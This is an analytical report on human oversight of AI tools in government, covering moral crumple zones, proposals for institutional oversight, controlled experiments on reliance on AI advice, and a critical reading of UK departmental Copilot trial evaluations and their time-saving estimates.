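In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the pattern in Green's third premise. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system.

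Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

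Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects to an explanation that blames only them. Designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Later cases follow the same pattern. When a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver faced possible criminal charges. The car had alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated properly, but he holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible.

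This could easily happen on a smaller scale in a parliament. If a member quotes an invented figure from a summary in a debate, the log will record which clerk approved the summary, but not who decided that one clerk could check 400 summaries in two days.

Defenders of human review reasonably reply that a person whose claim an agency has refused needs somebody who can listen, see why the case is unusual and change the result. Removing reviewers because they are fallible would leave that person with nobody to appeal to. Naming the official who reviews a case also makes it harder for anyone involved to say that the computer decided.

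Courts can also use rules on human review to expose review that exists only in name. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a court case about a bank whose staff never contested its credit score. The court concluded that their involvement was not meaningful. The Wisconsin court had considered it enough that judges were free to disagree with COMPAS, but this court looked at whether staff had ever disagreed with the score. A rule on human review is much less likely to legitimise a bad system if courts apply it this way.

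Green doesn't want to excuse operators altogether, but he thinks their accountability should depend on whether the agency should be using the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably expect them to oversee it. An institution can still name a reviewer under this view, provided it doesn't make the person who can correct a decision answer for the whole system. The clerk should have the power to correct a summary, but the person who answers for the summariser should be someone who could have refused to buy it or could have assigned a second clerk.

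### Making the institution prove its case

Green proposes replacing these policies with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved by the public or an elected body.

The justification first has to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the technology. For the rest, he considers how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

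| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it then needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor the arrangement after launch. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. The burden of proof is on the agency, so it can't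 use the system without the evidence.

The main practical objection is cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare such tests with checklists, which ask, for example, whether a reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an institution can complete one without learning whether its reviewer catches errors. Tests can show this, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not carry over to another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Where a supplier can withdraw a model at short notice, as one parliament found, the results could be out of date before anyone approves them. Green reserves his procedure for high-stakes uses, so it might well not apply to a committee's summarising tool.

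Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, builds on Green's proposal and borrows from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions because they don't assume that office-holders will be able or honest. These precautions give citizens a reason to trust the system as a whole. Laux wants to build the same "institutionalised distrust" into AI oversight. He separates people who can change a decision as it is made, such as the clerk, from those who audit it or hear appeals afterwards. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and he proposes six principles in response:

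- **Justification:** the institution shows that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people judge together, so that one person's bias or bad motive counts for less.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single oversight body gathers too much power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal, or hold somebody liable.
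- **Transparency:** the public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. For example, rotating auditors keeps them independent but leaves them less experienced. He also expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, which is a serious limitation if Green is right that the main problem is what people are able to do.

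A second reviewer may help less than expected. In the invented example, if two reviewers each catch 60% of the 50 errors and their misses are unrelated, eight errors pass, instead of the 20 that pass with one reviewer. But an omission that is hard for one clerk to spot is probably hard for the other, and if they miss the same errors, 20 still pass. Each may also leave the careful reading to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

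### What an institution would have to measure

The EDPS calls oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Counting approvals can't establish that, and the number of flags barely moved in the example while the reviewer's catch rate halved. To notice the decline, the institution would need to know:

- how many summaries are wrong before review, from an independent check of a random sample;
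- what share of the wrong ones the reviewer flags;
- what share of the right ones she flags, and how many of those she spoils;
- whether anyone corrects the errors she reports.

The second of these is the hardest to obtain once errors are rare. If a colleague rechecked 100 of the summaries that the reviewer had passed, he would find on average 0.4 errors before her vigilance fell and 0.7 afterwards, so he would probably find none either time. Planting errors, as the EDPS has suggested, is far more informative. Of 40 planted errors, the reviewer would catch about 24 before her vigilance fell and about 12 afterwards.

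The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are all wrong dates, a good result doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a missing argument. Someone must also remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before the summaries reach members. The institution would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

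## Controlled experiments on AI assistance and reliance

Researchers have run both kinds of experiment that Green recommends, some with members of the public and some with officials. Unlike most managers in working offices, the researchers decide at random who gets the AI's help and know which of its answers are wrong, often because they planted the errors.

### The Central Bank of Ireland trial

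In May 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland tested generative AI with 143 of its staff, about 7% of the total. Carey et al. (2024), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, had registered the design and outcome measures in advance, which made it harder for the bank to pick out flattering results afterwards. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) published the results under the same title.

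Staff chose one of two tasks. The document task had twelve questions about an insurer's published report on its business, governance and risks. The data task had six questions about an insurer's regulatory returns, with 40 figures to find. Everyone first did a shorter version of their task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to do the main task with or without a web application that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The time limit was 60 minutes. Markers who didn't know which answers came from AI users scored the document answers from 0 to 4 and the figures as right or wrong.

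| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality (out of 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 | 17% better |
| Documents: time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes | 34% faster |
| Data: quality (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 | 12% worse |
| Data: time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes | not significant |

The gain in document quality is probably smaller than 17%. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their scores on the first task, the gain fell from 0.32 points to 0.23, although two other statistical methods put it at 0.30 and 0.34. Some of the gain also reflects how they worded the questions. One question asked whether the report clearly identified the roles and responsibilities of the board, and a quarter of the people without AI answered with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned a 0 or a 1. The AI application usually wrote a longer answer. AI users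 averaged 2.56 on that question, and the others averaged 1.14. Assuming everybody answered every question, leaving this one out would cut the overall gain to about 11%.

The times are less certain than the scores, because participants did the tasks when it suited them and timed themselves. About a quarter of participants dropped out, some because of holidays or other work. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but they stayed comparable only if similar people dropped out of each.

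### Why help with one task did not carry over to the other

The bank let people choose their task, so the difference in results may reflect who chose each task rather than the application being better with text than with numbers. The data task attracted a high proportion of technical staff. Without AI, people on that task got 91% of the figures right, so even a perfect tool could have added only nine percentage points, while an unreliable one could have lowered accuracy by much more. People on the document task averaged less than half marks without help, so they had more room to improve.

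The results also varied within the document task. When asked for a succinct description of the insurer's business model, AI users averaged 1.10 and the others 1.93. A good answer needed information from all over the report, whereas the board's responsibilities were in one section. So "working with documents" is too broad a category for deciding where AI helps. If a committee clerk finds that her summariser reliably locates a landlord association's view on rent controls in a long submission, she still knows little about whether it can describe the association's whole case.

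Some errors in the data task came from how participants worded their requests. One question was about an insurer's solvency capital ratio, and some participants left out the word "ratio", so the application answered a different question. Another question needed figures for twelve lines of business. The application could supply all twelve at once, but some participants asked for them one at a time and lost the time they might have saved. AI users with more experience of such tools scored higher, which suggests that training would help, though experienced users may differ in other ways. The bank considered training a third group to write requests, but decided it had too few participants.

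The weaker half of the document group seemed to benefit most. With AI, their average rose from 1.38 on the first task to 2.12 on the second. Part of that rise is probably chance, since people selected for a low score tend to do better next time with or without help. The stronger half allow a fairer comparison. Their scores fell on the second task in both groups, to 2.28 with AI and 2.05 without it.

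GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and its successors are much better at working with data, so the 12% loss is a poor guide to how a current tool would do on the same spreadsheet. The more durable finding is that one tool can both help and harm people's work in the same institution in the same week, and they may not notice. In a survey after the trial, 66% of the AI users who replied called the application effective or very effective, although roughly half of the participants had been on the task where it lowered scores. Only 51 of 175 people replied, so those who liked it may be over-represented.

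### Following good and bad suggestions

The Irish trial compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, but it could not separate the effect of right answers from that of wrong ones because the application produced its answers live. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs in social services* by writing the suggestions themselves. Their participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Government staff, not these caseworkers, decide the applications, but both groups deal with the same rules.

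Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility. Auditors who check such cases for two American states had verified the correct answers. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each, supposedly from a chatbot. The share of suggestions that were correct varied by caseworker, from 53% to 100%.

| Suggestions correct | Caseworkers' average score |
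|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers made both of the mistakes that Lee and See describe, misuse and disuse. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, their accuracy reached only 65% even when every suggestion was right, so they must have rejected many correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". Telling the caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would have reduced disuse but increased misuse. They lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad, which is called sensitivity in signal detection theory.

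Even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by eight points, whereas the Irish application lowered scores on the data task. A short formula shows how both can happen:

change in accuracy = (a × share of cases only the AI gets right) − (b × share of cases only the person gets right)

Here a is how often people switch to the AI's answer when that is an improvement, and b is how often they switch when it is a mistake. Suppose a hypothetical tool is right 80% of the time, its errors are unrelated to its users' errors, and a and b are both 50%. Caseworkers who score 49% on their own would gain 15.5 percentage points. With the same tool and switching habits, the Irish data specialists, who score 91% on their own, would lose 5.5.

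This is awkward for an institution that relies on expert reviewers. Experts can spot more errors than novices, but they also have more correct answers to abandon when the AI is wrong. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, evaluates the chatbot behind the caseworker experiment and reports benefits "particularly for newer staff". Two of the researchers work for the company that developed the chatbot.

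In the medical experiment *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. Supporting citations made the physicians more likely to adopt the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A citation raised the rate of switching from 34% to 77% when the AI was right and the physician was wrong, and from 8% to 65% when the AI was wrong and the physician was right.

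By the formula above, citations at those rates improve accuracy only if the cases where the AI could correct the physician outnumber those where it could mislead by more than about four to three. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for all of the change. The result is still a concern for a clerk whose summariser links every sentence to a submission. The link helps her if she opens it, but just seeing it may persuade her to accept a sentence she would otherwise have questioned.

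### Following advice that fits existing beliefs

A reviewer's opinion of the person concerned can also affect whether she accepts the advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants.

In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants who believed it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than the others did, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines in particular.

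That conclusion is narrow because the experiment compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, and people may defer too much to both. A benefits officer who accepts a wrong risk score without looking at the file has failed as a reviewer, even if she would have accepted the same score from a colleague.

The second experiment repeated the test but varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

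Selective adherence can make the outcome of a review unfair even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low scores to 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers, and reviewers reject 60 of the majority teachers' scores but only 40 of the minority teachers' scores. Then 40 majority teachers and 60 minority teachers are left with a wrong score, a disparity that an audit of the algorithm alone would miss.

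The civil servants in the third experiment showed no more automation bias than the earlier participants, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to the danger. That is plausible, but they had no results for civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants might always have behaved differently from the public, or they might have recognised what the question was about and answered carefully.

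Other Dutch officials did follow advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), police officers using a mock system trusted and followed the policing recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. The civil servants' result therefore doesn't apply to all officials. Perhaps the civil servants guarded against an ethnic stereotype they knew to be unacceptable, while the police officers saw no reason to distrust their own experience.

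The officers' behaviour need not have been a mistake, though. If an officer and a system are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is correct about 84% of the time, so it is reasonable for the officer to trust the system more in those cases. The problem arises if the officer always assumes the system is wrong when they disagree. *‘Just like I thought’* points out that this habit would correct a faulty system, but would also stop a fair one from correcting the officer's biases.

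### How visible errors change reliance

The experiments above measured how people respond to advice at a single moment. Two other experiments, from 2026, examined what people learn from a tool's track record. Their participants were not officials.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. They stated the most they would pay for each try, the computer drew a random price, and they paid that price only if they had bid at least as much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think a try is worth, so their bids are more informative than answers to a question about trust would be.

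People who had seen the tool fail once in ten tries bid $0.27 on average, those who had seen three failures bid $0.24, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, a try would be worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. Errors therefore reduced reliance only a little, since bids fell by six cents while the value of a try fell by 20. The people who had watched the best tool undervalued it most, much as the caseworkers did with the best chatbots. The comparison between bids and value is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

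Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were $0.23 for simple diagrams and $0.25 for complicated ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A clerk may therefore be about as wary of a summariser that gets a date wrong as of one that muddles a difficult legal argument.

These participants had an unusual advantage because they saw every failure and then a summary of the error rate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this feedback. In four experiments, people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The first experiment used 123 students. In the first four discussions, one version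 of the assistant always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. The fifth discussion measured how much people had come to rely on the assistant.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they did not, the figures were 38% and 48%. Without this feedback, participants did not learn how good the assistant was by talking to it, and those who had just received four pieces of wrong advice in a row were no more sceptical than those who had received four pieces of right advice.

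This experimental evidence supports the worry that a clerk will keep using a summariser because she doesn't notice what it omits. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of errors, rather than build slowly as people saw the assistant perform well. Staff left to learn a tool's weaknesses from experience may therefore rely on it too much from the first day until someone tells them which outputs were wrong. Regularly checking a random sample of outputs and giving the clerk the results would show her the tool's errors, as the correct answers did for the students.

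In the last of Jones and colleagues' four experiments, AI assistants persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find a preference for machines, perhaps because their human adviser was an expert, while Jones and colleagues used other participants. The form of the advice may also matter. In another of the four experiments, a conversation with an AI persuaded people far more often than a bare statement of its answer, and the prediction about a teacher that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used is closer to the bare statement. Research on risk scores may therefore understate how readily people follow a chatbot.

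### Prompts that force people to think

If reviewers can't judge an AI output well at a glance, a designer could add a "cognitive forcing function", a step that users must complete before they can go on, such as answering a question about the AI's reasoning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these on 214 people in the UK and the US, none of whom were officials.

The participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including a summary of a news article and a reworked set of council minutes. Each came with the AI's plan for producing it. Ghosh and colleagues had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the corresponding drafts contained the same errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group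 did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered the question about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". These results are weaker than the paper's headline conclusion that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, because they leave it unclear whether either question is better than none.

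A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the pattern in the simple averages throughout. In this analysis, people who answered the assumptions question had lower odds of an accurate verdict than people who had no prompt. The group with the highest average accuracy becomes the lowest, and the tasks with planted errors, where people did worse on average, become the ones where they did better. This pattern would appear if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones, in which case the prompt did help. Until somebody settles this, an institution shouldn't buy a tool because it has this feature.

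Participants rated the combination of both prompts as more helpful than either alone, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. A parliament that asked its clerks which safeguard they found most useful could easily choose one that doesn't help them catch more errors.

### Registered trials in Australia and Sri Lanka

Two further trials were designed for government officials, but no results have been published for either. Leigh and Wong (2024) registered an Australian experiment, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, with 10 to 20 public servants. Each was to complete four fictional policy tasks of up to 30 minutes, two with AI and two without, and senior public servants were to mark the work. Comparing each participant's work with and without AI removes differences in ability between people, which the Irish trial had to adjust for. With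 so few people, however, one or two unusual participants could change the result. The trial was due to end in October 2024, and its registry entry contains no findings.

The Sri Lankan trial was still in development when its researchers registered it in mid-2026. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva et al. (2026) plan to give 30 officials access to a platform that searches government documents and evaluation reports, summarises them and cites its sources. Another 30 will work without it. All 60 draft or review policy documents, which is closer to a committee clerk's job than answering a quiz is. The researchers plan to provide access from September 2026 to September 2027.

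The main outcomes are officials' attitudes to evidence and to AI, and their self-reported use of evidence. The researchers will also check whether the policy documents cite more research. An increase in citations would be more convincing, because officials who have had a new tool for a year may say they value evidence more without using more evidence. With 30 officials in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, so finding no difference would not rule out a modest benefit.

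### What happens outside the experiment

The Sri Lankan officials are due to have a year to form habits, whereas the Irish staff had about an hour with their application, and many spent some of it exploring what it could do. A clerk in her eighth month is no longer exploring, and may have learned where the tool fails, stopped checking for failures, or given up using it. The caseworkers' chatbot also had a 14-week live pilot, and its use tended to decline over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The experiment could not have predicted this decline, because its participants saw a suggestion beside every question whether they wanted one or not. Departmental trials last longer and involve more people, but they often depend on staff to estimate their own time savings. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions relied heavily on surveys for its six-month trial of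 Copilot with 3,549 staff (DWP, 2026).

Workload is also hard to reproduce. Participants in an experiment have one task and a reasonable time to do it. Even so, 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because, they argued, real caseworkers are distracted too. Nobody in these experiments had to clear hundreds of submissions in a few days. A prompt that makes people stop and think when they review five drafts could be something they click through without thinking by the fiftieth.

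The participants also had no manager waiting for the result. Officials may have to justify rejecting a score, or meet volume targets, as Robodebt's reviewers did. These experiments did not include such pressures, but an experiment could do so by, for example, making half the participants explain every disagreement with the AI.

Anthis and colleagues' participants could win at most 50 cents on a diagram, and no family lost its food assistance because of a caseworker's wrong answer. With real consequences, officials might check more carefully because a mistake could harm somebody. They might also follow the system more closely, because an official who wrongly overrules it has to answer for the decision alone.

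## Evaluations of AI assistant trials in government departments

In a departmental trial, officials use an AI assistant on their own work for months, with their managers waiting for the results. This resembles a committee clerk's working conditions more closely than an hour of test questions does. But evaluators seldom assign the tool at random, and they usually don't know which of its answers are right.

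Three British evaluations cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The largest, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covers a trial with 20,000 staff in twelve organisations. Two of these organisations, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Department for Business and Trade, also evaluated Copilot themselves. The latter published its results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The three studies probably share some participants, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials would be.

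| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Users who replied | 7,115 | 300 | 1,716 |
| People without Copilot | None | 6 interviewed, 5 observed doing set tasks | 2,535 surveyed |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | 72% satisfied, no evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

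### From 26 minutes a day to two weeks a year

Towards the end of the cross-government trial, users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes. It calculated that this would come to 13 days over a full working year.

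The same day, in a press release, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* turned this into a headline, and added that the trial's savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. Neither document sets out the steps, but the figures fit a working year of about 230 days and a working day of about seven and a half hours:

- 26 minutes × 230 days = 5,980 minutes, or about 100 hours;
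- 100 hours ÷ 7.5 hours = about 13 working days per person;
- 13 days × 20,000 people ÷ 230 days = about 1,130 people.

Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so "nearly 2 weeks" understates the result. That figure may come from dividing working days by seven instead of five.

The calculation's assumptions matter more than that slip. It applies an estimate from one three-month trial to every working day of the year and leaves out the time staff spend learning the tool. According to the government's note, it also averages the self-reported savings across all 20,000 participants, although only 7,115 answered the survey.

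Those who answered used Copilot more than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders did not open it even once in a typical 30-day period. The saving shrinks if the people who did not use it, or did not reply, saved nothing:

| Assumption | Minutes a day | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saved as much as those who replied | 26 | 13 |
| The inactive 20% saved nothing | 21 | 11 |
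| Nobody who failed to reply saved anything | 9 | 5 |

The last row is an extreme case, since many people who ignore surveys still use the software. But all three rows use the respondents' own estimates without adjustment.

A parliamentary committee also questioned the figure. In a letter published by UK Parliament, it asked how the "curiously specific" 26 minutes had been calculated. It also asked whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of introducing the tool, which the time estimate doesn't show.

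The government suggested that the gains could rise significantly if the whole civil service used AI. Its press release quotes a DWP work coach "involved in the trial" who had helped a self-employed customer revive her small business. But DWP gave Copilot licences only to central office staff, and according to its evaluation, frontline staff such as those in jobcentres had no access during the trial. The coach may have used a different tool. Either way, the time headquarters staff saved on briefings is a poor guide to how much time a benefits officer would save between appointments.

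### Who got a licence, and who replied

DWP is unusually frank about the weaknesses of its trial. It gave out licences first come, first served, often to people nominated by a manager or colleague. This led to self-selection, because people who like new technology are more likely to end up with the tool and may also be more inclined to praise it. DWP found that users and non-users differed only modestly in grade, age and job, but much more in their experience of AI and most of all in their initial interest in Copilot.

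DWP also had no baseline because it did not survey anyone before the trial. It asked people about their initial interest in Copilot only after they had used it for months, and those who had come to depend on it may have remembered being more interested than they were.

Finally, all the results were self-reported by staff. DWP warns that some people tend to agree with survey statements, and that users may have given generous estimates because they were enthusiastic or wanted to keep their licences. The second motive was probably common, since 77% of users said they were extremely interested in an extension beyond March.

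The Department for Business and Trade came close to avoiding the first problem. It gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the other 30% to a random sample of staff. If it had also surveyed a random sample of staff without licences, it would have had a proper experiment. Instead it asked only licence holders to keep a diary for a week. Roughly 18% of the randomly chosen holders did so, compared with about 35% of volunteers, and they supplied only about 54 of the 300 diaries.

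The Department for Business and Trade found no difference in satisfaction with Copilot between the two groups and treated its respondents as representative. But 54 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and those who agreed to keep a diary may have liked Copilot more than those who didn't. The 72% of respondents who were satisfied amount to 215 of the 1,000 licence holders. However, very few respondents said they were dissatisfied, and most of the remaining 28% skipped the question.

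Evaluators also measured use in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. The Government Digital Service reported an adoption rate of about 80%, but counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the past 30 days. In the Department for Work and Pensions' survey, 65% of users said they used it daily. The Department for Business and Trade took its figures from Microsoft's records, which showed about 64% of licence holders active in a given week and 30% on a given working day. Licence holders made an average of 1.14 requests to Copilot per working day.

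A clerk who opened Copilot once a month would count as an adopter under the first definition. Records of daily use are much better evidence of whether a tool has become part of people's work, but they don't show whether it did the work well.

### What a comparison group added

DWP tried to make up for the missing baseline by surveying staff without licences, selected to match the users' grades and business areas. Its main analysis compared the time the two groups spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. DWP used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for other measured differences between the groups, and treated the remaining difference in time as the effect of Copilot.

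The estimate depends heavily on one of those characteristics, interest in AI. Copilot appeared to save between 10 and 12 minutes when DWP adjusted for characteristics such as age, grade and job, but 19 minutes when it also adjusted for interest in AI. DWP's explanation is that keen users may take longer over these tasks in the first place, for instance because they enjoy refining an email, so a simple comparison hides some of the time they save. That is possible, but the adjustment relies on the interest people remembered having, which is the measure the trial is most likely to have changed. However, DWP chose this version of the analysis before it collected the data, so it did not simply pick the largest number.

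DWP also presents the 19 minutes as the time a user saved per day across the eight tasks, but it is the average saving per task. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. They add up to 155 minutes, which would mean that Copilot saved each user more than two and a half hours a day.

Users reported much smaller savings. About 30% thought they saved more than an hour a day, 33% between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% less than 30 minutes. These answers average about 37 minutes by the Government Digital Service's method. Either Copilot saved people four times as much time as they noticed, or users and non-users differ in how they spend or report their time for reasons largely unrelated to Copilot.

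The second explanation is more likely. DWP's analysis estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task other evaluators found it did poorly. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, scheduling took longer with Copilot once the time people wasted on the tool was included. If DWP's comparison shows a large benefit on a task where Copilot hardly works, some of the benefit it shows on other tasks is probably not due to Copilot either.

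So the 19-minute figure is not a stricter estimate of the same quantity as the cross-government trial's 26 minutes. A comparison group is valuable, but it can't make a trial's estimate reliable if the people in it differ from the users in the respect that matters most.

### Faster work and better work

Staff at the Department for Business and Trade recorded in diaries how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then corrected these figures by counting the time spent as a loss if someone threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot.

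| Task | Hours saved before correction | Hours saved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Images are the clearest example of extra work created by Copilot. It makes them much faster than a civil servant could, but few civil servants needed them. A survey that measures only the time a tool saved cannot account for this extra work.

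Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of diary entries for each task gives about 610 hours for the 300 respondents, or roughly 25 minutes per person per working day. This is almost exactly the cross-government figure. The correction makes the estimate somewhat better, but it still depends on respondents' guesses about how long each task would have taken and on who chose to keep a diary.

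To check those guesses, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12m 37s | 41m 34s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7m 30s | 7m 43s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
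| Making a slide | 10m 47s | 18m 30s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25m 01s | 20m 33s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only two or three people did each task in each group, so one unusually slow reader could account for much of the gap on summaries. The pattern is still plausible, because the Central Bank of Ireland's larger experiment also found better work on documents and worse work on data. The slide is the most instructive result because a survey of time savings would have counted it as a success. Copilot users finished it almost eight minutes sooner but got most of it wrong.

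The department found no robust evidence that the time people saved made them more productive, and colleagues without licences told interviewers they had noticed no improvement. The department adds that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it, so whether Copilot affected productivity remains unknown.

The Government Digital Service could not establish how its participants had used the time they saved. At DWP, 89% of those who saved time said they spent it on other work, and about 60% said they used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. Such gains may be real but hard to count. If a committee clerk saves two hours on summaries and spends them reading 20 more submissions in full, the committee's briefings get better but their number stays the same.

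Better records of ordinary work would help departments evaluate AI assistants. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) criticised departments for looking at costs at too high a level to see where they could become more productive. *Bosses need better insight on how civil servants spend their time* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the committee also wanted departments to make better use of technology that tracks staff time. The committee's report was not about AI, but time records from before a trial would supply the baseline that the Copilot evaluations lacked, although they would not have revealed the inaccurate slide.

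### How carefully staff checked the output

The evaluations' findings on oversight are mixed. DWP's interviewees said they reviewed and edited Copilot's output, and saw this as part of their professional responsibility. One user concluded that doing a task by hand would have been better, because checking the results for relevance had taken so long.

In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, users reported spending less time checking than they would have without Copilot in 51% of email entries and 48% of meeting entries. This may be sensible if Copilot's drafts contain fewer mistakes than their own, but it could also be a sign of automation bias, in which users accept its drafts too easily. Some users admitted that they might not review an output thoroughly if nobody else was going to see it.

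When asked whether Copilot had ever given them false or misleading information as fact, 22% of respondents said yes, 43% said no and 11% didn't know. The department recognises that some may have failed to spot it. Nobody planted errors or rechecked a sample of the outputs, so there is no way to tell how many of the 43% received false or misleading information without noticing.

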